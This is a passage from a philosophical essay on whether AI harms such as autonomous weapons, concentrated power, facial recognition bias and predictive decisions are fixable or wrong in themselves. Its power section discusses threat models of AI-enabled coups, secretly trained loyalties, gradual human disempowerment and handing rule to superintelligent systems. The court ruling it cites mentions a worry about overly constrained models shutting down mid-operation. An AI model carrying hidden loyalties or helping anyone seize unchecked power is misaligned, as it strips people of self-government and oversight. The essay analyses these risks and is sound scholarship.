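Several of these arguments depend on the weapon being more than a tool but less than a person. Some fail if it is only a tool, because the officer who launches it then kills with it as he would with a missile. Others would no longer apply if the weapon were a moral agent, able to understand what it did and to answer for it.

| Objection | Would flawless accuracy answer it? | Would moral agency answer it? |
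|---|---|---|
| It may kill the wrong people | Yes | Not by itself |
| Nobody is responsible for the deaths | Only for mistakes | Yes |
| Nobody who decides respects the target as a person | No | It could |
| It cannot kill for the right reasons | No | It could |
| Soldiers gave up their right only to moral agents | No | Yes |
| A human being must decide | No | No |

Giving a weapon moral agency would be a different kind of improvement from making it more accurate, and it is doubtful that using such a weapon would still be the same practice. A weapon that could understand an order, refuse it and deserve punishment for what it did would be more like a soldier. Simpson and Müller report that Sparrow saw a further problem, which is that a machine that could suffer punishment would probably have a life with moral value, so sending it to war in place of a human would bring no moral gain.

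The result of the repair test therefore depends on how the practice is defined in the first step. These objections are to constitutive wrongs if the practice is letting something that is not a moral agent choose whom to kill, but not if it is letting a machine choose, because some machine might one day be a moral agent. Pope Leo's rule against entrusting lethal decisions to artificial systems makes no exception for a machine that is a moral agent.

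### Anthropic and the Department of War

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's reasons, which differ for the two uses.

The objections that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises to using today's AI in fully autonomous weapons concern contingent harms. He writes that the best current systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that these weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. He does not say that it would be wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. He says that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that Anthropic had offered to help the department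 make the systems more reliable.

By contrast, he calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". AI can already combine scattered records of people's movements, web browsing and associations into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. A more capable system would presumably do this better, which would strengthen his objection. He supports the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence, so he seems to consider mass surveillance of a country's own people wrong, not surveillance in general.

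The objection to autonomous weapons is usually the standard example of one that better technology could not answer, yet here the company treated them as a problem of reliability and guardrails. Amodei has also raised a different worry, telling an interviewer that constitutional protections depend on having people in the armed forces who would disobey an illegal order, and that a swarm of autonomous drones might not offer this protection. More reliable drones could make this worse if reliability meant carrying out every order from their commander.

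The department wanted no such exceptions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's contracts with AI companies allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

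Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. An appeals court in Washington sided with him two to one on 25 September. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

The repair test applies to the government's objections too. A model shutting down mid-operation is a contingent harm, which engineers might be able to rule out. But the department could also object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its product may serve, and that objection would stand however reliable the product was. Amodei accepts that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions and that it may choose its own contractors. He objects to the uses the department wanted and to the threats it made when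 Anthropic kept its terms.

The courts have disagreed about those threats. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The appeals court in Washington rejected the retaliation claim in the case before it. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 20 November Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant one.

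None of this settles whether autonomous weapons are wrong. Even if Anthropic and the department agreed that reliability was the only issue, they could disagree about who should decide when the weapons are reliable enough.

### The treaty talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In November 2026 its members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating binding rules, a step that requires all 128 parties to agree. More than 100 countries wanted a new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to negotiate a treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

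Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. The talks ran past their Friday deadline and through the night. On the morning of 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which might not be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will now continue until 2028.

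Løvold says that the proposed instrument has no clear content, so the countries have not committed to any particular reason for restricting these weapons. A working text they discussed in 2025 relied mainly on the existing law of war. It would have prohibited autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law, for example because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A sufficiently accurate weapon could escape such a prohibition.

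The same text called for human judgment and control suited to the context, and this requirement is harder to classify. Some people want human control because machines make mistakes, and others because they think a human must decide. In 2018 the ICRC observed that countries generally accepted the need for some human control without always making clear whether their reasons were legal, ethical or military. Leaving out the reasons makes a text easier to agree on, but the disagreement could return as the weapons improve. A country worried only about mistakes might then want to relax the requirement, while one that thought a human must decide would have no reason to.

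## Concentration of power

Some people object to a handful of companies controlling the most capable AI because they expect the people in charge to abuse that control. Others object to being at anyone's mercy, even if the people in charge turn out to be kind. Critics often raise both objections at once, but a guarantee against abuse would answer only the first.

### How AI could concentrate power

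Fortune (2026) describes a long-standing fear of "industrial capture", in which a few companies develop powerful AI in close cooperation with governments, and the AI's safety depends on the incentives and rivalries of the people in charge. In 2023 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called the prospect of a few companies controlling the industry the "number two problem", after the threat AI might pose to human survival.

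Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could make it easier for a small group, or even one person, to seize a country. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, and can fail when too many of them refuse. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer people to agree. Davidson and colleagues worry about systems designed to obey a single leader, loyalties secretly trained into a system, and a few people having sole use of the best AI for hacking, planning and weapons. The defences they suggest include technical measures, such as checking systems for hidden loyalties, and controls on access, such as making sure that no one person controls the systems alone.

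People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed people to take part. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and that reason weakens if most of its money comes from taxes on AI profits. Companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that use AI instead, and those companies can spend some of their profits on changing laws and public opinion. Votes and consumer choices then have less influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of power could become effectively irreversible.

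More reliable machines would not remove these dangers and might make them worse, since a system that works well can replace soldiers and workers more easily. Unchecked control does not by definition involve abuse, because the people who held it might all behave well. But nobody knows how to choose such people reliably, and even a trustworthy leader has successors. So under present conditions, unchecked control in practice always carries a risk of abuse. That risk is a strong reason for checks, whether or not being subject to unchecked power is also a wrong in itself.

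### The kindly master

The usual argument that concentration of power is a wrong starts from a slave whose good-natured master never gives him an order and lets him choose his own work and friends. But as Simpson (2017) puts it in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, he does as he wants "only by her leave". She could change her mind at any time and he could do nothing about it, so most people would say that he is not free.

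The philosopher Philip Pettit bases his theory of freedom on the idea of domination, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they use it. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who used the word *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will. Interfering can mean removing one of your options, attaching a penalty to it, deceiving you about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. Suppose your employer could fire you for your political opinions but lets you say what you like at election time. Pettit would say that you have latitude but not liberty, because you speak with the employer's permission.

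He does not think we need protection from every such power. He gives most weight to security in the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house, making contracts and managing your own affairs. His "eyeball test" is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them.

Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

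1. It wrongs people to keep them subject to a power to interfere at will in their basic liberties, even if nobody ever uses it.
2. Unchecked control of advanced AI would give whoever held it such a power over a great many people.
3. A safer AI system would leave that power in place, and so would a kinder controller.
4. So neither a safer system nor a kinder controller would answer the complaint.

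The first premise is odd in that the kindly master, unlike the stranger who naps in your bed, seems to wrong someone by doing nothing, though she does keep her slave each day when she could free him. Pettit adds that people can have a complaint about domination even when nobody is to blame for it, and that they should then address it to whoever can put things right, usually the state. A company that came by its power innocently might therefore still owe people an effort to bring that power under control, and a government might owe them laws requiring that effort.

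The second premise is about a possible future. Today's AI companies have competitors, and courts can rule against them. Pettit distinguishes having the power to interfere with someone from possibly acquiring it. Only the first is domination, though the second is worth worrying about if it is likely. On his definition, one early sign would be a company's ability to secretly change what an assistant tells millions of users. Deceiving people about their options counts as interference, so this ability would give the company some power over users even if the assistant always told the truth.

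### Doubts about domination

Niko Kolodny thinks that Pettit and his fellow republicans have misdescribed what is wrong with slavery. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that the slave's real complaint is that he ranks beneath another person. On Pettit's account, a master can dominate a slave who doesn't know she has any power over him. As Pettit explains Kolodny's account, the slave is the master's inferior only if her power shows itself in their relationship, because she uses it or welcomes it, or because he fears it or feels grateful that she leaves him alone. Kolodny also thinks that an inequality of power is less objectionable, or not objectionable at all, when something tempers it, for example if the weaker person can easily leave.

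Pettit compares the two accounts using Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. He says that on Kolodny's account, Nora's problem would be solved if Torvald were full of goodwill and perhaps regretted his power, whereas a republican would want to change the law. This may be a little unfair to Kolodny, because on his account Nora would still be Torvald's inferior if she felt grateful to him for not using his power.

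If Kolodny is right, a kinder controller of AI could in principle answer the complaint, but only if the controller took no satisfaction in the power and nobody feared them or felt obliged to thank them. Those conditions would be hard to meet. Kolodny's account also seems less suited to gradual disempowerment, in which people may lose control without any particular person rising above them. In his *Replies* to critics, Kolodny discusses Elena Icardi's argument that another republican, Dorothea Gädeke, can identify an objectionable kind of power that his account misses, because she treats domination as systemic.

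Thomas Simpson argues that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. Suppose a slave has three masters, and it takes two of them to interfere with him. One wants to, but the other two refuse. The slave depends on their continuing to refuse, so those two dominate him. Simpson argues that the slave would not be free even if all three masters were kind, because he could do what he wants only with their joint permission and would still be wise to stay on their good side.

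Simpson's real-life version concerns a Dalit, a member of a group that other castes treated as untouchable, who takes water from a village well. Within living memory, people lynched Dalits for this. Simpson imagines that every villager has sincerely come to reject caste. The Dalit then has nothing to fear, but only their own convictions restrain the villagers. Pettit holds that a master's good convictions do not make her slave free.

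Everyone lives among people who could gang up on them. The state can protect us from each other, but Pettit thinks the people must then be able to resist the state. Simpson argues that any people strong enough to resist the state could also dominate each of its own members. He concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

Pettit replies that citizens who can check a government have ready-made ways of doing so, such as voting and going to court, but no such plan for persecuting a neighbour. He compares them to drivers, who avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no shared plan for attacking cyclists. He accepts that hostile racists in a café dominate a newcomer if each racist knows that the others would back him up. So whether a crowd already dominates someone or only might do so can depend on what its members know about each other, which could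 change in minutes.

Even if Simpson is right that nobody is perfectly free, it matters how few people could take away the freedom we have, and his example of the masters can illustrate why. Suppose each master has a 10% chance of turning hostile in a given year, independently of the others. A slave with one master then has a 10% chance of suffering interference, while a slave with three masters, at least two of whom must agree, has a 2.8% chance. In reality people influence one another, so the difference would probably be smaller. A dictator usually needs thousands of people to go along with him, and AI-enabled coups are frightening because that number could fall to a handful.

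One might reply that the slave's only complaint is the risk that his master will become cruel. Some republicans also give risk a central place. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes republicanism as the view that people are unfree if they face a risk of arbitrary interference, and examines what part probability should play.

Pettit thinks that another person's power over you is a reason for concern separate from the probability that they will use it. Two tenants might each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing their home this year, one because the river may flood and the other because her landlord can evict her whenever he likes. Only the second has to flatter her landlord. But someone who thinks that only the risk of harm matters can count having to flatter him as another harm. The two views would disagree only if the landlord were certain never to evict anybody and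 the tenant didn't know that he could. Pettit would say that he still dominates her, but it is hard to feel much indignation on her behalf. In realistic cases, both views support taking away the landlord's power to evict at will.

### Power that answers to somebody

A central bank committee of a dozen or so people can raise the cost of borrowing for a whole country, and the nine judges of the US Supreme Court can strike down a law that millions of people wanted. Few of us feel enslaved by either. The law defines their powers, their members must give public reasons for their decisions, and there are procedures for removing members who misbehave. By contrast, Pettit says that life-savers on a beach would dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim, even though that power would not extend beyond the beach.

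If Pettit is right, the constitutive wrong is unchecked control over people's basic liberties, not concentration of power alone. A company or government could give up that control without giving up AI. The encyclical's complaint about a few people choosing the morality of everyone's AI could also be resolved without giving up AI.

Pettit describes three ways in which a state could dominate its citizens, and a remedy for each. They have rough counterparts for anyone who controls AI:

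| Power of a state | Counterpart in AI | Pettit's remedy for states |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping people in against their will | Leaving people no other system to use | A right to leave |
| Treating similar people differently at will | Cutting off or misleading chosen users | General laws and independent courts |
| Making whatever general laws it likes | Deciding alone what the system will do for everyone | Elections, and freedom to contest decisions |

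These remedies do not guarantee everyone the decisions they want. Suppose the state builds a prison near your house. Its decision passes what Pettit calls the "tough-luck test" if you have good reason to think that the proper procedure would have led to the same result even if no official had anything against you.

Competition between AI companies helps with the first row of the table. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But people whose employers or governments use AI to make decisions about them can't escape those decisions by switching chatbots.

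Companies already exercise power through algorithms, for example by deciding what people see online. In *Power and AI* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that to justify such power we have to consider what it is used for, how it is used and who uses it. Suppose a social network removes abusive posts accurately and applies its rules consistently. A user could still ask what entitles the company to make rules for everybody, and making the filter more accurate would not answer her question.

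Anthropic uses similar criteria in its constitution, which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic itself, concentrate power illegitimately. It suggests judging legitimacy by whether people gain and use power through a fair process, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether they act openly. The requirement of checks is closest to Pettit's concern, because a president who won a fair election and openly announced that she would ignore the courts could still dominate everyone in the country.

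A machine that refused to help with a coup would do what reluctant soldiers and officials have done in the past. Engineers might be able to build in this refusal, but its value as a remedy depends on who can retrain the machine. If the company could remove the refusal whenever it liked, the public would be relying on the company's goodwill, as a slave relies on the goodwill of a kind master. If nobody could retrain the machine, it would have unaccountable power.

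Simpson gives an example of interference without domination. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and the friend promises to return it no sooner than 24 hours after he asks. The friend restricts his drinking, but on terms that he set. A built-in refusal could protect the public in a similar way if a court or regulator answerable to the public set the terms and the company could not change them alone. Engineers would have built part of the remedy, but it would work because the company answered to the court or regulator.

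### A benevolent machine

Some people working on AI expect a superintelligent machine to rule and hope it will be benevolent, though nobody can guarantee that a human master will stay kind. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who told her that this was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls such resignation the industry's "silent consensus" and urges people to reject it. In a lecture at Harvard, he said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," not because they agree it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

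The question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reason that refusing would be irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare this to giving up driving once self-driving cars are safer. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, who said in February that when lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

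Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Altman said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination", and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", the same words Altman had used earlier that month about a gradual handover (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without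 actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report.

Both men say they oppose rule by AI. Amodei's reason resembles Pettit's because it would apply even to a ruler that governed well. Suppose a superintelligent machine ran a country better than any parliament and never treated anyone cruelly. Pettit counts a system as an agent if it can reliably pursue its goals in varying circumstances, guided by its picture of the world. The machine would meet this description, so everyone in the country would need its permission to live as they chose.

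Kolodny thinks that only a human being can rank above another human being, so a machine could not make anyone its inferior, though the people who controlled it could make others theirs. He accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, but finds inferiority more clearly so. If someone would find it less humiliating to obey a machine than to obey the chief executive of the company that made it, they have some reason to prefer Kolodny's account to Pettit's.

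Engineers might hope to build a machine ruler that could not mistreat people. Simpson notes that, for Pettit, someone does not dominate you if an inner obstacle such as a phobia makes him unable to interfere with you. But a ruler has to interfere with people, if only to collect taxes and enforce the law. To avoid dominating them, the machine would have to be unable to interfere except on terms that the public had set and could revise, which would make it more like a civil servant than a ruler.

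Citizens could also vote to hand power to a machine. If they could take it back at the next election, the machine would remain accountable. A permanent handover would bind people who voted against it and children not yet born. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that a person cannot sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that justified letting him choose.

Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He thinks giving AI more freedom with tasks is clearly desirable in many cases, though he would accept limits, such as on how independently AI builds its own successors. Driving is an easy case because the law can set rules for the car and regulators can take it off the road. Other tasks are closer to governing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible future economy in which AI systems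 distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Whoever decides everybody's income has a great deal of power over them, even if we call the decision a task. Asking whether people could challenge the decision and take it back may be more useful than asking whether it counts as a task.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) says that Amodei's writing, and more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic, reasonably suggest that he supports a handover despite his denial. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the denial matches what Amodei has always said in public. But Mowshowitz also thinks that no company has a better plan, and that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

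His pessimism is a problem for accountability as a remedy. People can hold an official to account only if they roughly understand what she is doing and can replace her without disaster. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 20 years people "will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If people could not hold a superintelligent system to account, relying on it would in practice mean being dominated by it, and the remedy would be to avoid building it or to limit how far it could surpass us. Altman and Brockman propose such limits but maintain that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

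### Fewer developers

Concentrated control might also make AI safer. If anyone can download a powerful model, nobody can recall it when it turns out to help people make weapons. A regulator can inspect three laboratories more thoroughly than thirty, and companies with fewer rivals may feel less pressure to rush. If each laboratory had a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 6% with three laboratories and about 45% with thirty.

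This seems to conflict with the calculation about the slave's masters, where having more masters made the slave safer. But the masters had to act together, while any laboratory can cause a disaster alone. Spreading power makes people safer when more people have to agree before anyone can do harm, but it can make them less safe when it lets more people do harm by themselves.

The companies disagree about which danger is greater. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China develop powerful downloadable models, but not for a complete ban on such models. A day later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to "personal superintelligence" as a safeguard against a future controlled by a few companies and governments. Each man's proposal would suit his company's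 business, since Anthropic sells access to models that others cannot download, and Meta wants billions of people to use its assistants.

Pettit's theory does not favour wide access to AI for its own sake. He thinks that without law, domination would be widespread, because the strong could interfere with the weak as they pleased. Similarly, a neighbour with a dangerous enough AI system could dominate a whole street. People might therefore be freer with a few developers whom the public could hold to account than with thousands of unaccountable ones.

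But somebody has to hold those few developers to account. A government that licensed only three companies could inspect them closely, but it would also need to pressure only three companies if it wanted AI for a purpose the public would reject. The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War shows that governments and developers can disagree sharply about what an AI system should do. To keep the overseers themselves accountable, Pettit would divide authority among bodies that can check one another. For example, a legislature could write the licensing rules, an independent agency could inspect the laboratories, and courts could hear appeals from companies and members of the public.

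## Facial recognition and predictive decisions

Facial recognition has led police officers to arrest the wrong people, and they can also use it to identify people who went to a protest. More accurate software would make mistaken arrests rarer, but it might make the surveillance of protesters worse. People raise a similar mix of objections to decisions based on predictions, for example when a court keeps a defendant in jail because a computer rates her likely to reoffend.

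### Unequal errors

Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares that list with the one for another photograph. If the lists are similar enough, the software reports a match. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, with the owner's stored face, while police trying to identify a stranger may compare one photograph with millions of others.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of bias in this field, tested software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph, a technology related to facial recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru found that people with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another. They assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and used it to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the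 Chinese company Face++. The products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on newer versions of the products in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++, from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The bias was therefore contingent, and companies seem to have reduced it more quickly after somebody published their results. Lower error rates would not satisfy a person who objects to a machine assigning her a gender at all.

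Facial recognition software can fail by missing a true match or reporting a false one. The US standards agency NIST tests for both, and its *FRTE Demographics* reports that missed matches depend heavily on the quality of the photograph, and that poor lighting can make them more common for people with dark skin. False matches vary between groups even when the photographs are good, sometimes because the developer trained the software on too few faces from one group. In 2019 NIST found that false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100.

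Large differences in false match rates between demographic groups remain. In June 2026 NIST's Patrick Grother presented results for searches of a large database (Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*). One algorithm returned a false match in 1 of every 16 searches for East Asian women, but in only about 1 of every 1,300 for East European men.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* compares successive products from eight developers and finds that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing reduced their performance differences across race, sex and age, while SenseTime's grew. The chief scientist of one leading company told the researchers that it sees racial differences of about 1.5 times in practice, far smaller than those NIST found. The report concludes that developers can reduce the bias but cannot yet eliminate it. Some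 of the bias is therefore contingent, but the rest cannot yet be separated from the technology in practice.

Police can also make a false match worse. By March 2026, the United States had at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false matches, most of them of Black people. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a man in a hood. Officers had steered the victim of the crime towards identifying Gatlin, which they later admitted was improper.

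### What equal error rates would leave

Even if engineers made the error rates equal, some people could still bear more of the errors than others, depending on where the cameras are. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and its staff searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, shops in a neighbourhood where they scan 50,000 faces a week would produce five false alarms, while shops in a neighbourhood where they scan 10,000 would produce one.

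More accurate software can produce more errors in total if people use it more. A stadium that compares 50,000 spectators with a watch list of 1,000 people makes 50 million comparisons. Even if only one in a million produced a false match, the stadium would get about 50.

Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters after a false match, has said that he would object to facial recognition even if it never made a mistake: "I don't want my daughters' faces to be part of some government database." He worries that officers might come to their door because a camera had recorded them at a protest.

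In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology*, Selinger and Hartzog (2020) quote Williams and argue that accurate recognition might be more dangerous, because people in power would find it irresistible and use it more. They expect people to stay away from protests and places of worship for fear of ending up on a watch list, and police to use minor offences as pretexts for monitoring journalists. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group that Buolamwini founded, quotes Hartzog calling the technology "incredibly harmful when it's inaccurate and incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets".

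Most of this is a prediction about how officials and citizens will behave. If the prediction is right, better engineering won't help, but the harms are still contingent, because a government could have the technology and not abuse it.

Hartzog's more recent *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* relies on a different idea, obscurity, which is roughly the protection we get from being hard to find or recognise. Hartzog argues that facial recognition destroys obscurity, that everyday uses make people stop expecting it, and that the law fails to protect it. A system that can name everyone in a crowd removes their obscurity by working as intended, so this loss is constitutive of scanning crowds to identify people.

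It is less clear that the loss wrongs anyone. People in a small village can all recognise one another, and they don't usually wrong each other by doing so. But their recognition is mutual, while a person in the crowd has no idea who is watching her or what they know. Anyone who thinks domination is a wrong can add that the police would have this power over her even if they never looked her up.

Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, agrees with Hartzog and Selinger about surveillance but has a more basic objection to attaching numbers to faces at all. Administrators and scientists have measured and sorted human bodies for centuries to define and rank races, and Stark thinks facial recognition continues this practice. In his view, even a system that mapped every face perfectly would be "irredeemably discriminatory".

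If Stark is right, the wrong is constitutive of every use of facial recognition, including unlocking a phone. This seems too strong, because a phone can tell its owner apart from other people without putting her in a racial category or ranking her. Stark would also consider allowing tightly regulated devices that help people with impaired sight. He could say that their benefits outweigh the wrong, but it is at least as plausible that the wrong depends on how people use the numbers that represent a face.

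### Warrants and other limits

Opponents of a ban often argue that the law can control facial recognition as it controls wiretaps. Montana and Utah require police to get a warrant. Maryland allows its use only for certain serious crimes and requires prosecutors to tell the defence about it. In Detroit, police can't put someone in a line-up on the basis of a software match alone.

Rules like these would answer much of the objection when police have a photograph of a suspect and want his name. A judge can ask whether they have good reason to search for him, and an officer who only wants to know who attended a protest should fail to get a warrant. A complete ban would also have prevented police in New Delhi from using facial recognition to identify almost 3,000 missing children.

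But a warrant to search a database leaves everyone else's face in it, which was Williams's complaint. Selinger and Hartzog report that in 2020 the FBI could search about 640 million photographs, including driving licence pictures, but held only 145 million fingerprint records. Scanning a crowd for one suspect also means scanning thousands of people whom nobody suspects of anything. As with the neighbours in the covert surveillance example, a judge's good reason for finding the suspect doesn't apply to them, though it may outweigh their complaint.

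Police may also violate the spirit of the rules. New York's police department treats a match only as a lead, yet its officers arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had first described. A supporter of warrants can answer that courts should throw out evidence when police break the rules. Hartzog thinks American law is more likely to make mass surveillance normal than to prevent it. If he is right, police cannot in practice use the technology without these abuses, and a ban could be justified without showing that facial recognition is wrong in itself.

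### Seven flaws in predictive decisions

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues criticise the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what will happen to them. An example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. Supporters say such systems are accurate, efficient and fair. Wang and colleagues examine eight of them, describe seven recurring flaws, and argue that the approach fails "on its own terms". They also argue that developers should have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

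A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A court might correctly predict that a defendant will miss her hearing without knowing whether jail, a text message or a bus fare would prevent it. Records of who missed past hearings are not enough to settle this. Better data could help, but they would have to come from trying different responses and comparing the results.

Developers often can't measure the outcome they want to predict. A court wants to know who will commit a crime, but its records show who was arrested, which also depends on where the police patrol. This flaw is easier to fix in some fields. A bank can observe directly whether borrowers repay, though it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have.

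The people in the training data may differ from the people the system is used to assess. A model trained on data about defendants in one city may work badly in another, or in the same city ten years later. Retraining the model on recent local data would fix this for a while.

Many social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Larger models and more detailed records may improve predictions, but some of the causes happen only after the decision. For example, whether someone reoffends may depend on whether she finds a job next spring. A court could ask for ever more information about her life, but this would raise a new objection about privacy.

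Groups may also fare differently in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot remove. Suppose a court uses the same program on two groups, and people in group A reoffend more often than people in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged, but would not | 100 | 40 |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20% | 5% |

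In both groups, the program catches 60% of those who would reoffend, and 75% of its flags are correct. But among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The court could equalise that figure only by making the program less reliable for one group or letting it miss more reoffenders in the other. Only perfect predictions or equal rates of reoffending would remove the conflict, so under present conditions prediction cannot in practice avoid some unfairness of this kind. Facial recognition is different, because improving it for one group need not make it worse for another.

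Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes time and staff, which reduces the savings that made the system attractive. An agency could pay for appeals, and better software could explain its predictions more clearly. Even then, a person could only correct the facts that went into the prediction, such as a false record of an arrest in Ohio. She couldn't prove that she will not commit a crime next year.

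People change their behaviour once they know what a predictive system rewards. Job applicants who learn that a program screens for certain words will use those words, whether or not they can do the job. Developers can choose signs that are harder to fake, or they can keep the criteria secret, but secrecy makes decisions harder to contest.

Wang and colleagues argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, efficiency and fairness that supporters promise, so their case would be much weaker against a system that did. They think developers could not easily redesign the systems to avoid these flaws. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on developers, but it doesn't show that predicting what people will do always wrongs them.

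### Judging people by what others did

A different objection would apply even to accurate predictions. Suppose a 19-year-old waits in jail for his trial because 40% of defendants like him failed to come to court. He has never missed a hearing, but he is losing his freedom because of what other people did. With more data, the program could compare him with a smaller group of more similar people, but he would still be judged by their behaviour.

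Suppose a man is detained because a program predicts that he will miss his court hearing. Even if the program is never wrong, so that he really would have missed it, he could still say that he has not missed it yet and was entitled to the chance to turn up. If that is a good complaint, detaining people because of a prediction is a constitutive wrong.

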